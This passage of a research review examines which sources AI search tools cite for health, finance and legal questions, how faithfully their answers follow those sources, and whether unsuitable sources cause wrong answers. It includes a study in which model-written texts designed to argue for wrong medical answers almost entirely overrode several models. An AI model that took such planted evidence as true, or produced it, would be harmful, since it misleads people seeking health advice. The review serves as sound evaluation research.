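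*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found the opposite, that AI search surfaces more low-credibility sources than ordinary search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* suggests that the ratings used in that study, from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, may have been too coarse. But one of the three alternative rating systems uses the same website's ratings, and AI Overviews still scored better under it. The type of search or the date more likely explains the different results. *The Rise of AI Search* used a fixed set of queries in 2024 and 2025, while Google was changing AI Overviews quickly. Over that period, the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to more than 66%.

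The sources an AI Overview cites can change within a few days. When the same trending search produced an overview on two different days, the two cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. On average, about 16% of the pages cited by either overview appeared in both. Answers about dehydration may be more stable, since the facts don't change with the news. Still, a one-time snapshot such as SE Ranking's can estimate the overall mix of sources well but may not show which links a particular parent will get.

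### How closely AI Overviews follow their sources

The researchers behind *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also split the answers into 98,020 separate claims. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare each claim with the text of the pages that the AI Overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

- For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the point.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim.
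- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims of the 19 categories, at 5.2%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews. If they were of average length, they contained about 950 claims, about 50 of them unsupported. The researchers think Google may apply stricter requirements to "Your Money or Your Life" topics. That is possible, but the result could also reflect the many clearly written health reference pages, which a model can follow without much interpretation.

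The 11.0% is well below the fidelity failure rates of 30% to 33% for Google's Gemini models in CiteTrace, partly because a claim passed if any page cited in the AI Overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. CiteTrace tested each passage against its own link. The more lenient test is reasonable for a parent who wants to know whether an answer has any basis in its sources, but the stricter test is closer to what a parent experiences when clicking the nearest link to check a dose.

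The 11.0% may also be too high because the researchers did not collect the text of social media posts or videos. A claim based only on a YouTube video therefore counted as unsupported. They estimate that about 5.3% of claims would remain unsupported even if the missing posts and videos backed every claim they could have. Grok seems to have made few mistakes, as human reviewers agreed with its verdict in 98 of 100 cases.

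AI Overviews that cited highly rated sites were hardly any more likely to stick to what those sites said; the correlation between source quality and fidelity was 0.045. Replacing blogs with hospital pages would therefore probably not reduce unsupported claims much, although it could make the supported ones more reliable.

### Chatbots on surgery questions

Chatbots may cite quite different sources from AI Overviews. In the audit of ChatGPT by Jacques and colleagues, about 64% of the health sources were hospitals, government bodies, professional associations or journals.

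Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, compared nine chatbots in August 2025. They asked six common questions about surgery, such as the signs of appendicitis, once as they stood and once with a request for references. They then rated the quality of the references from 1 to 5. These are the mean scores for six of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Without a request | With a request |
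|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | No references | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 4.48 | 4.49 |
| Perplexity Research | 3.78 | 4.28 |
| Perplexity Search | 3.90 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.48 | 3.74 |
| Grok 4 | 3.18 | 3.72 |

Two versions of ChatGPT had the lowest and highest scores. Health portals, news sites and blogs made up 54% of ChatGPT-5's references, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Journals and similar articles made up 47.3% of ChatGPT-5 Think's references. Knowing that an answer came from ChatGPT therefore isn't enough to predict its sources.

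The types of source also varied by topic. Answers to the two cancer questions cited more journals and professional or charitable bodies, while answers to the weight-loss surgery question cited more health portals. Sidhu and colleagues suggest there is more commercial material online about weight-loss surgery.

The audit used only six questions, so its exact scores mean little, and newer models have since replaced most of the chatbots it tested. The three authors rated the references themselves and agreed closely with one another. They may have valued journals more than a patient would, since a paper on hernia repair can be an excellent source but unreadable to someone about to have the operation.

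They did, however, check whether the references were real. About a third of Grok 3's references were invented or irrelevant. Some of the invented references across the chatbots had plausible web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. An audit that counted addresses without opening them would have recorded these as citations of a leading hospital.

### Changes in late 2026

The mix of sources cited in AI search has continued to change since these audits. *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) reports on a study by Semrush, another company that sells search-marketing tools. YouTube led citations in Google's AI Overviews and Reddit dominated them in ChatGPT, while TikTok gained citations on all four AI platforms in the study.

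The headline figures cover whole platforms, not health answers alone. They are also relative changes, so a rise of 52% could mean from 4% to about 6% of citations, or from 20% to about 30%. If health answers followed the general trend, SE Ranking's December 2025 figure for YouTube would now be too low. But health answers may not have followed it, because in the spring of 2026 AI Overviews cited social and video platforms less often for health than for any other topic except climate.

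## Audits of live AI search on finance and legal questions

A page about tax or eviction can be right in one place or year and wrong in another, whereas advice about a dehydrated toddler changes slowly and is much the same in Melbourne and Manchester. Researchers have audited AI search much less on finance and law than on health. Many of the available citation counts come from marketing companies, and they show which sites AI tools cite but not whether the cited pages applied to the person asking.

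### Commercial interest and dates in finance

Suppose a saver asks an AI search tool about opening a retirement account with a particular broker. She wants to know what the broker charges, how much she may pay in this year and whether the account is a good choice. Each type of source could help with part of this and mislead her on the rest:

| Source type | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
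|---|---|---|
| Official | The tax authority's limit on payments | The page may give last year's limit |
| Research | How fees affect savings over decades | Too general for one broker's charges |
| News | A dated report that the limit has changed | Out of date after the next change |
| Wiki or forum | What it was like to move money out of the account | Old threads quote old limits |
| Blog or social media | A plain explanation of how such accounts work | The author may earn a referral fee |
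| Company | The broker's own price list | The broker wants her to open the account |

The suitability matrix gives a 3 to both the broker's price list and its article on why savers should choose the account. The price list is the best source for the broker's charges because the broker sets them, but the article is an advertisement.

Many comparison sites earn commission when a reader opens an account, although they look more neutral than brokers. Their fee tables may be accurate, but these sites have a reason to leave out cheap brokers that pay them nothing, and readers can't tell from the table which brokers are missing.

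Nobody seems to have measured how many finance citations lead to pages that earn commission. *AI Search Is a 3rd-Party Citation Problem With an On-Page Corroboration Base*, by the search-marketing consultant Solis, comes closest. Solis looked at the ten sites that Google's AI Mode, Gemini and ChatGPT cited most for leading brands in three industries. For the finance brands, the brand's own site made up 20.6% of the mix and competitors' sites 19.8%, so about 40% came from companies with something to sell. News, review and comparison sites made up another 19.4%. Solis left the "paid" category empty because a list of sites can't show which pages were sponsored or earned commission.

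The text of an answer can also steer savers toward particular products, regardless of its links. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared survey respondents' questions with the advice a language model gave them. Fewer than 3% of the respondents named a particular investment by its ticker symbol, yet the model often recommended specific products and providers, sometimes including Vanguard's. The paper did not examine the sources of the advice, so it is unclear whether the product names came from sellers' pages.

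An AI tool could cite a tax authority's page, repeat it accurately and still give the saver the wrong limit on payments, because tax authorities often keep guidance for earlier years online for people who file late. A tax authority is the obvious source for the limit, and in Australia the tax office was the most cited site for accounting searches, according to DNHQ Research's *AI Overviews in E-commerce (Australia, 2026)* (2026).

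Source suitability matters more for tax questions now that Google answers more of them itself. Search Engine Land's *What gets cited most in health, finance, and YMYL in AI Overviews* reports figures from the search-marketing company BrightEdge, which found AI Overviews for none of the tax-planning searches in May 2024 and for 63% of them by December 2025.

### Jurisdiction in law

Now take a tenant in Melbourne whose landlord has told him to leave, and who asks how long he has. Australian states write their own tenancy laws, so the answer depends on the law of Victoria:

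| Source type | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official | The notice periods, from Victoria's legal aid service | A page from New South Wales describes another state's law |
| Research | How courts have read the law | It may discuss a law that the state has since replaced |
| News | A dated report that the rules have changed | It may leave out exceptions or the starting date |
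| Wiki or forum | What a tribunal hearing is like for a tenant | The writer may live in another state or country |
| Blog or social media | A plain account of the steps | The author may have no legal training |
| Company | A Melbourne law firm's up-to-date guide | The firm wants clients, and may act mainly for landlords |

The matrix gives the New South Wales legal aid page a 5 and the Melbourne firm's guide a 2. For this tenant the guide is the better source, despite the firm's interest in winning clients. The legal aid page may be accurate, current and clearly written, but it doesn't give the deadline that applies to him. Jurisdiction therefore works badly as one item in an average like SourceBench's, where high scores on other items can offset a low one. It makes more sense to check jurisdiction first and discard any page that fails.

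Even a rule from the right place may not apply to the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a US federal rule allowing 30 days to appeal. The citation passes the usual checks because the rule exists and sets a 30-day limit. But another provision may apply, such as the same rule's 60-day limit when the federal government is a party.

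AI tools often have to guess the jurisdiction because people leave it out of their questions. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, without naming a place. The answer began by stating its assumption that the user was in California, which would at least alert a reader elsewhere. The researchers work in California, so the model may have had some clue to their location.

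### Government sources in Chinese AI search

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between law, finance and healthcare. The researchers put 614 queries to the AI assistants Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They ran each query three times on each assistant's website and app, mostly in June and July 2026. After cleaning, they had 160,860 citations from queries covering 21 industries.

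| Field | Share of citations from government sites |
|---|---|
| Law | 14.7% |
| Healthcare | 8.2% |
| Finance | 5.2% |
| Most consumer fields | 1% to 4% |

The assistants cited government sites more often on YMYL subjects, but in finance the difference was small. One reason may be that many finance questions are about which product to choose, such as a savings account, and government sites don't recommend specific products. Online shops and booking sites supplied only 1.2% of finance citations and 2.0% of legal ones, compared with 21.9% for hotels. Finance answers may still have cited sellers, because banks and insurers probably counted as company sites, but Zhen and colleagues don't give a separate figure for company sites in finance.

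Each cited site also received a composite search-quality score from 0 to 1. The YMYL fields averaged 0.483, slightly below the consumer fields' average of 0.512. If the score measured trustworthiness, this would suggest that the assistants used weaker sources for law and medicine than for restaurants.

The formula explains most of the puzzle. The number of a site's pages in the index of Baidu, China's main search engine, makes up 40% of the score. A rating from the marketing-data company 5118 makes up 30%, and the age and type of the site's registration make up the rest. The score therefore measures how prominent a site is in ordinary search, and government sites are not very prominent:

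| Type of site | Mean score | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias | 0.788 | 5.7% |
| Industry portals | 0.601 | 24.1% |
| Social media and independent creators | 0.525 | 16.4% |
| News | 0.488 | 28.8% |
| Online shops | 0.473 | 7.6% |
| Government | 0.366 | 4.5% |
| Company sites | 0.262 | 12.9% |

Citing more government pages lowers the average score, even if it makes the sources more suitable. On these figures, an extra seven percentage points of government citations would lower the score by about 0.01, roughly a third of the gap between the two groups. The rest of the gap must come from other differences in the mix of sites. Zhen and colleagues say that the score reflects search performance, not institutional credibility. A company that used the score to filter legal sources would remove many government sites before social media.

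The government share doesn't show whether a page was still in force or came from the right province, and it may overstate how much official pages contributed to the answers. A language model rated how closely each answer matched each cited page, and government pages averaged 0.200, against 0.290 for social media. Any score below 0.30 counted as a citation the assistant listed but hardly used.

The 614 queries covered 21 industries, so the figure for each field probably rests on a few dozen queries at most. The results also depended on how people reached the assistant. For the average query, only 19% of the sites cited by either Qwen's website or its app were cited by both. The lead authors work at a research institute linked to Aidso, an AI-search monitoring tool, and used that tool to collect the data. They designed the queries to study brand visibility, so the queries may not reflect what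 someone with a legal problem would ask.

### ChatGPT and AI Overviews on health and finance

BrightEdge's *Institution or Platform* (2026) compares the sites that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews cited in the United States in the week of 23 August 2026. It measures "citation presence", the share of tracked questions for which a tool cited a given site at least once. A site cited five times in one answer counts once, so these percentages aren't comparable with shares of all citations.

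For health questions, ChatGPT's five most cited sites all belonged to government agencies or non-profit hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health led with 43%, followed by MedlinePlus with 33% and the Mayo Clinic with 27%. YouTube wasn't in ChatGPT's top ten, but in AI Overviews it ranked above every clinical source, much as it did in the German and US health audits.

For finance, BrightEdge published the percentages for each tool's top five sites but named hardly any of them:

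| Tool | Top site | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 51% | 29% | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 19% | 15% | 14% | 14% | 11% |

Google relied heavily on one site, while ChatGPT spread its citations more evenly. Whether Google's reliance on one site is good for savers depends on the site. It would be reassuring if half of all answers cited the tax authority, but if they cited a comparison site, its commercial interests could influence those answers.

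BrightEdge names only one site in ChatGPT's finance list, Simply Wall St, which ranks fifth. The site publishes articles in which contributors argue what a company's shares are worth. These articles are hard to classify in the matrix, because they would pass as company pages but fail as forum posts. Their valuations are also opinions rather than facts, and a contributor can be open about the reasoning and still be wrong about the price.

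BrightEdge included business technology as a comparison because Google's strictest standards don't cover it. YouTube again came first in AI Overviews, and the US standards agency NIST came first in ChatGPT. The difference between the tools therefore seems to depend little on how sensitive the subject is.

BrightEdge sells software that tracks citations, and the article invites readers to request a demonstration. Its finding that every tool and subject has its own list of favoured sites gives readers a reason to buy that software. The company doesn't publish the questions or say how many there were, so outsiders can't check whether they resemble what people ask. It also says that YouTube's presence in health answers rose to about 1.8 times its June level in July "and held", but the August figure in its own table is 1.58 times.

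A much older comparison illustrates how the choice of questions can shape such lists. In February 2025, Deda (2025), in *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT vs. AI Overviews*, tested 40 queries from New York, with ten each on health, politics, law and finance. These were the most cited sites for law and finance across the three tools:

| Law | Finance |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | NerdWallet |
| Forbes | YouTube |
| NordVPN | Forbes |
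| White & Case (a law firm) | Reddit |
| Avvo (a directory of lawyers) | CNBC |

None of the ten listed sources is official. NordVPN probably made the list because some of the ten legal queries were about VPNs and banned websites in China. It sells software for getting round internet restrictions, so it has an interest in how people answer such questions. All three tools have changed a great deal since then, so the lists are now mainly of historical interest.

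### Finance and law in trending searches

*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the audit of trending US searches, covered finance and law in much more depth than health:

| | Business and finance | Law and government |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3,360 | 2,924 |
| Searches with an AI Overview | 26.2% | 9.6% |
| Citations | 7,944 | 2,708 |
| Mean credibility of cited sites, from 0 to 1 | 0.751 | 0.714 |
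| Mean credibility of other links on the page | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Citations from social and video platforms | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Other links from social and video platforms | 49.4% | 37.8% |

The average credibility scores for finance and legal citations are close to the 0.737 for health, so the three subjects hardly differ on this measure. But only 63% of the finance citations and half of the legal ones have a score. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the sites without a score are mostly social platforms and companies' own sites. The finance average therefore leaves out many of the banks and brokers whose interests matter most.

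The trending searches are also unlike the saver's and the tenant's questions. A trending finance search is likely to be about a share price or a company in the news, and a trending legal search about a famous trial or a new law. As with health, such searches tend to lead to news sites, which the credibility score favours.

AI Overviews also differ more from Google's ordinary results in finance than in healthcare. Search Engine Land reports that BrightEdge's earlier tracking found 65.7% of finance citations came from pages outside the top 100 results, compared with 22.5% in healthcare. The extra weight that Google's ranking gives to expertise on YMYL topics therefore offers savers little protection. Google says AI Overviews have their own "even higher bar" for these topics, but outsiders can't see how Google applies it.

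### How little research covers legal sources

No academic audit seems to have taken a broad set of ordinary people's legal questions, classified the sources that live AI search cites for them and checked whether those sources apply in the user's jurisdiction. The matrix study by Seo and colleagues includes many legal pages, but it tested models through their developer interfaces and did not account for jurisdiction.

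Marketing companies have collected most of the data. Hartzer, writing on AI search for law firms, points out that BrightEdge tracked nine industries in the year to February 2026, but not law, and that companies selling to lawyers have filled the gap. DNHQ Research's *AI Overviews in Legal (Australia, 2026)* (2026) is the most useful of these studies. It covers 6,466 results pages for legal searches in May 2026, of which 48.8% had an AI Overview. Legal aid services, the family court and a government family-advice site together received 8.4% of citations, Reddit received 2.2%, and no Australian law firm received more than 0.6%.

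Some of the cited sources may also cover the wrong jurisdiction. Justia, a US legal directory, received 0.7% of citations, more than any Australian firm. Some of the cited Justia pages may have defined general terms such as "mediation", which would do little harm, but others may have given Australians US law. The legal aid citations may have a similar problem, because three states' services are in the top ten and DNHQ Research doesn't say how often each was cited for searches from its own state.

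The ten most cited sites account for only about 19% of the citations, and the article doesn't sort the rest by type. The top ten include Indeed, a job site, so some of the "legal" searches were probably from people looking for work. DNHQ is a marketing agency that sells search services to law firms and uses the figures to recommend the kind of pages it can help them build.

Two US citation counts are narrower still. 5WPR's *Legal AI Visibility Report 2026* (2026), from a public relations firm, found that Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 6% of 2,447 citations, but it used only 24 questions. CLM Sequoia's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Google AI Mode Rarely Recommend the Same Law Firms* covers 107,716 citations, two-thirds of them to law firms' websites, but every question asked the tool to recommend a lawyer. A firm's own site is a reasonable source for what the firm does, and the results don't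 show which sources AI tools use to explain the law.

In *AI as the New Front Door to Legal Services*, Cook examined how AI Overviews used the websites of 50 US law firms as sources. They cited pages with details of local procedure or state law more often than generic ones, which is encouraging for someone in the tenant's position. But they often chose shorter, more direct pages over fuller ones, and Cook warns that summaries may leave out the limits on where a rule applies. Cook advises law firms on marketing and describes these patterns without giving counts.

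Academic researchers have mostly studied other parts of the problem. Escher and colleagues tested whether 23 chatbots give advice that US courts reserve for lawyers. When users stated their location, 21 of the 23 gave such advice more often. The researchers didn't examine cited sources, and the results don't show whether the advice followed the law of that location. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2025) checked whether legal citations exist and support the stated rule, but a citation from the wrong state could pass this check. In a test of 50 questions, a simple web-search system scored 0.22 out of 1, while systems that retrieved sources before drafting an answer scored about 0.75.

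The law is also harder to find in some countries than in others. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that Canada has a free database of judgments from all its courts, whereas the United States has no single equivalent. Where judgments are behind a paywall, an AI search tool may have to cite a law firm's summary instead.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* suggests changing the jurisdiction or date in a question while keeping the topic the same, a test that would fill part of the gap. A researcher could repeat the Melbourne tenant's question as if the tenant lived in Sydney, and then as if it were asked before the last change in the law. If the tool cited the same pages each time, at least some of its answers would rest on law that didn't apply.

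## Whether unsuitable sources lead to wrong answers

Audits that count blogs, forums and company pages rest on the assumption that such sources make answers worse. A page does so only if it is wrong on the point in question, the model takes the point from it, and nothing in the model's other sources or training corrects the error. A model can also make a mistake when it has retrieved a reliable page. To find out whether the sources matter, researchers must also check the answers, or change the sources and see whether the answers change.

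### Three answers and what they cited

In one example Seo and colleagues describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that people should avoid exercise after giving blood because they are more likely to feel faint, bleed or bruise. The model copied this almost word for word from a fitness app's blog, so the citation scores 5 for fidelity but 1 for suitability. The advice is still sound, and much the same as what blood services tell donors.

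In another, someone asked what "significant" would have to mean for it to be true that 99% of people infected with Covid have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die, but that counting only deaths was far too narrow a standard. It cited an archived page from the CDC, the US public health agency. This citation scores 5 for suitability and 1 for fidelity, because the figure of 99.4% isn't on the page. The page does, however, estimate 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections up to September 2021:

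share who survived = 1 − (921,000 ÷ 146,600,000) = 99.4%

The page also estimates 7.5 million hospital admissions, about 5% of infections, which supports the point in GPT-5's answer that death is too narrow a test. The 99.4% figure is calculated correctly, but the answer should have shown the calculation, because a reader who searches the page for "99.4%" won't find it.

The last case is a question about how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, which matters because too much vitamin A is toxic. All ten models in the benchmark correctly answered that ordinary fish oil contains hardly any and that people shouldn't confuse it with cod liver oil. Claude's two models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all six of their citations supported the text. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 17 of their 20 citations failed on fidelity. Across all ten models,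 29 of 48 citations failed, yet none of the answers was wrong. The answers probably came from training or from pages the models didn't cite.

Seo and colleagues also give an example closer to what people fear from unsuitable sources. Asked whether probiotics prevent illness after a swim in dirty water, Perplexity's Sonar wrote that daily probiotics are recommended to strengthen the gut's defences, and cited a commercial probiotics blog. The researchers searched the blog page for six key terms from Sonar's passage and found none. So even here, the doubtful claim doesn't seem to have come from the cited page, though it may have come from a similar one.

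These are hand-picked examples. Seo and colleagues did not mark the models' answers as true or false, so their benchmark can't show how often an unsuitable source accompanies a wrong answer.

### Copilot on dietary supplements

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, checked both answers and sources. Between July and September 2023, they asked Microsoft's Copilot, then called Bing Chat, in Japanese whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements was effective against each of six conditions. They put these 180 questions to each of Copilot's three response modes. Two doctors classified the evidence for each supplement as showing that it was effective, ineffective or uncertain, and then classified Copilot's 540 answers in the same way.

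Only 179 answers (33.1%) matched the evidence. Someone who picked one of the three categories at random would be expected to do equally well.

The most worrying errors were false claims that a supplement works. The doctors found good evidence for only three of the 180 pairings: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Across its three modes, Copilot could have been right to call a supplement effective at most nine times. It called one effective 220 times, so at least 211 of its 361 errors were false claims of effectiveness. Most of the others must have confused "uncertain" with "ineffective", which matters less to someone deciding whether to buy a supplement.

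Copilot's sources were poor as well. Of 3,081 citations, 61.4% linked to blogs, personal articles and other unregulated medical sites, and 1.5% to government sites. Liu and colleagues class 72.7% of the citations as unverified. Their "verified" group is defined loosely, since it includes supplement manufacturers and Wikipedia, which are both unsuitable for medicine under the suitability matrix. But the unverified group includes Bing's own search pages and dead links, which are not really sources.

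Bad sources and bad answers therefore occurred together, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the answers with the worst sources were the ones that were wrong. The nearest they come is a comparison between conditions:

| Condition | Answers that matched the evidence | Answers that called the supplement effective | Citations from unregulated medical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 49% | 17% | 54.5% |
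| Joint pain | 48% | 32% | 58.6% (average of three) |
| Diabetes | 34% | 34% | 58.6% (average of three) |
| Obesity | 26% | 47% | 68.9% |
| High blood pressure | 24% | 61% | 58.6% (average of three) |
| Constipation | 19% | 53% | 69.7% |

The average of 58.6% for joint pain, diabetes and high blood pressure is calculated from the totals in the paper. The answers were best on cancer, which had the smallest share of unregulated sites, and worst on constipation, which had the largest. But answers on joint pain were right twice as often as those on high blood pressure, although the two seem to have had similar shares of unregulated sites. The subject may also explain much of the pattern. Liu and colleagues point out that health authorities take a clear position on supplements for cancer, and that supplement makers in Japan rarely advertise them for it. Training alone would then make a model's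 answers about cancer more cautious.

Some evidence suggests that the sources contributed to wrong answers. The reviewers found that Copilot mostly repeated claims from the cited pages without evaluating them, and only about 10% of answers included a citation that didn't support the claim. But how the model wrote its answers also mattered. The three modes reportedly used the same model and search results, yet the "creative" mode called supplements effective in 29% of its answers, compared with 48% for the "balanced" mode.

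Microsoft has since merged the modes, and the data are more than three years old, so the accuracy figure says little about Copilot today.

### Which?'s tests of money, legal and health questions

In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? put 40 common questions on money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. One of the tools, AI Overviews, appeared for only 28 questions, so the group's experts reviewed 228 answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", such as telling people to consult a professional, so they don't measure accuracy alone.

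Which? published examples instead of a full list of errors and sources. Several of the errors had little to do with unsuitable sources:

| Question | What went wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| How to invest a £25,000 Isa allowance (for tax-free savings) | ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice that the limit was £20,000 | The researchers put a false figure in the question, and the tools accepted it |
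| Rights when broadband is slow | AI Overviews and Meta AI said customers could leave any contract without penalty | The tools missed that this applies only to providers that have joined a voluntary code |
| Whether travel insurance is necessary | ChatGPT said Europe's Schengen countries require it | The rule exists, but only for travellers who need a visa |
| A travel question | Copilot listed Which? as a source but ignored its advice | Misuse of a good source |
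| How to claim a tax refund | ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms known for high fees, alongside the free government service | Unsuitable sources |

The broadband and insurance errors may have occurred because a poor page left out the exception, or because the model missed it on a good page. In *Can you trust AI?*, Which?'s own article on the test, Laughlin adds that the tools often missed differences in the rules between parts of the UK. Using a page from a suitable publisher wouldn't necessarily have prevented that.

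The tax refund case is different because the link could harm readers even if the answer described the refund process perfectly. The link could send them to a company that overcharges, and Which? had heard of such companies submitting fraudulent claims. Checking only the answer's text would not have revealed this risk.

Which? also objected to two citations of Reddit. AI Overviews used a three-year-old thread to answer a question about when to book flights, and ChatGPT cited Reddit when asked whether vaping is worse than smoking. But Which? doesn't report an error in either answer. The vaping mistake it describes came from Meta AI, which advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking, contrary to the National Health Service's recommendation.

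In a later test, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Scores for accuracy alone ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. One error can be traced to unsuitable sources. When the researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying they were in the UK, ChatGPT cited US websites and said insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. UK insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the answer might not declare a condition and could have a claim refused. The US pages may have been accurate for Americans, but they covered the wrong country, and the suitability matrix doesn't take country into account.

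Other errors in this test have several possible explanations. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024, which they could have found as easily on an old official page as on an old blog. ChatGPT recommended a pensions advice service that no longer exists and invented a savings product, which no accurate source could have described.

As in the earlier test, some of the citations that looked least suitable accompanied answers with no reported errors. AI Overviews cited an Instagram reel about how many Isas a person can invest in, and a YouTube video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread about council tax. Which? considers such sources a problem because anyone can post on these sites, which is also why they score low in the matrix.

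Google replied that 15 queries were not a representative sample. OpenAI said it got different results in its own test with ChatGPT's search switched on. If search was off for some of Which?'s questions, any errors in those answers came from the model's training, not web sources.

### The Guardian's investigation of AI Overviews

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published examples of false or misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews. The most strongly criticized example, described in the Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts called this "really dangerous". According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, the advice was the opposite of what patients should be told and could make them less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

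This error could have come from a wellness blog that recommends low-fat diets to everyone. It could also have come from a hospital page about another disorder of the pancreas, for which a low-fat diet makes sense, if the model applied that advice to the wrong patients. Replacing blogs with hospital pages would fix the error only in the first case.

The other well-known example was a search for the normal range of liver blood tests. The AI Overview gave many numbers without allowing for a patient's sex, ethnicity or nationality. A laboratory can properly publish the ranges it uses, and a model can copy them correctly, but presenting them as valid for everyone is dangerous. A person with liver disease may compare a result with the wrong range and decide not to see a doctor. This looks more like the model omitting which patients the ranges apply to than choosing a bad source, although a page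 that never stated this would have the same effect.

Google had described AI Overviews as "helpful" and "reliable". On 11 January it removed some of the health summaries (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*), including the answer to "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" (Edwards, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*). Removing a summary stops it from misleading more people but doesn't change how Google chooses or reads sources for other questions, and a patient who words the search differently might still get a similar answer.

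In its reply to Which?'s 2025 test, Google said that AI Overviews sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". Misreading the page seems a fair description of what went wrong in the liver test answer, but this explanation also helps Google defend its choice of sources.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), describes the errors as putting users directly at risk. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and draws on news coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Guardian's examples show that dangerous answers reached the top of Google's results, but not how common such answers are.

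### Giving models good and bad documents

In all these checks, researchers looked at whatever sources the tools found. Difficult questions may lead to both poor sources and wrong answers, without the poor sources causing the wrong answers.

This problem affects part of the evidence in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024), later published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The study used 150 yes-or-no questions from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology. A typical question is whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. The track's organisers supplied the correct answers, based on current medical opinion.

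The most capable models answered about 80% of the questions correctly without search. Five models also answered questions after receiving passages from Google's results. The weakest model's accuracy improved the most, rising from 36% to more than 70% on one set of 50 questions. On the Covid questions, however, four of the five models did worse with the passages, presumably because they could already answer those questions correctly.

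When the researchers supplied the models with three passages at once, accuracy rose with the number of passages that gave the correct answer. The models hardly ever failed when all three were correct and did much worse when none was. But Google had chosen the passages, and its search results were also less accurate for the questions that the models got wrong. On the Covid questions that every model got wrong, only 6% of the top ten results gave the correct answer, compared with 53% across all the Covid questions. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect harder questions rather than worse passages.

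Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, largely avoided this by changing the document while keeping the question the same. They took 49 questions from the same TREC collections, each with at least one helpful and one harmful web page. A helpful page gave correct, credible and useful information, and a harmful one contradicted medical consensus. They gave each model one page at a time, or none, and measured how often its answer took the correct side. These are results for neutrally worded questions:

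| Document supplied | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, general health | Claude 3.5 Haiku, general health | GPT-5, Covid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 88.9% | 70.4% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 43.4% | 37.7% | 36.0% | 80.2% |
| Text that a model wrote to argue for the wrong answer | 2.6% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, one harmful page cut GPT-5's accuracy almost in half, which is strong evidence that a wrong page can cause a wrong answer. GPT-5 was only slightly less affected by such pages than the older GPT-4.1. All three models tested have since been superseded, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

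GPT-5 was much more resistant on Covid, where a harmful page lowered its accuracy by only six points, than on the general questions, which included obscure home remedies such as duct tape for warts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers train their models more carefully on widely discussed misinformation. If so, a bad source would do the most damage on less familiar subjects, where the model has little knowledge of its own.

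The model-written texts were far more misleading than the harmful web pages. They were designed to deceive, so an ordinary machine-written health page is unlikely to mislead as much. But the result does show that a fluent page can override what a model learned in training.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. When the question implied a false belief, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended a useless treatment, GPT-5's accuracy without a document fell from 81.6% to 66.7%. With a helpful page, it was 98.7%, the same as for a neutral question. Which?'s question about the £25,000 allowance also implied a false belief, and a page with the correct limit might have helped ChatGPT notice the error.

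Live search tools usually retrieve several pages, so a harmful page is rarely the model's only source. Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mixtures of good and bad evidence. They found that it could stay accurate when helpful evidence was present, and that the order of the helpful and harmful pages made little difference. This suggests that one bad blog among several good sources does much less harm than the single-page results imply.

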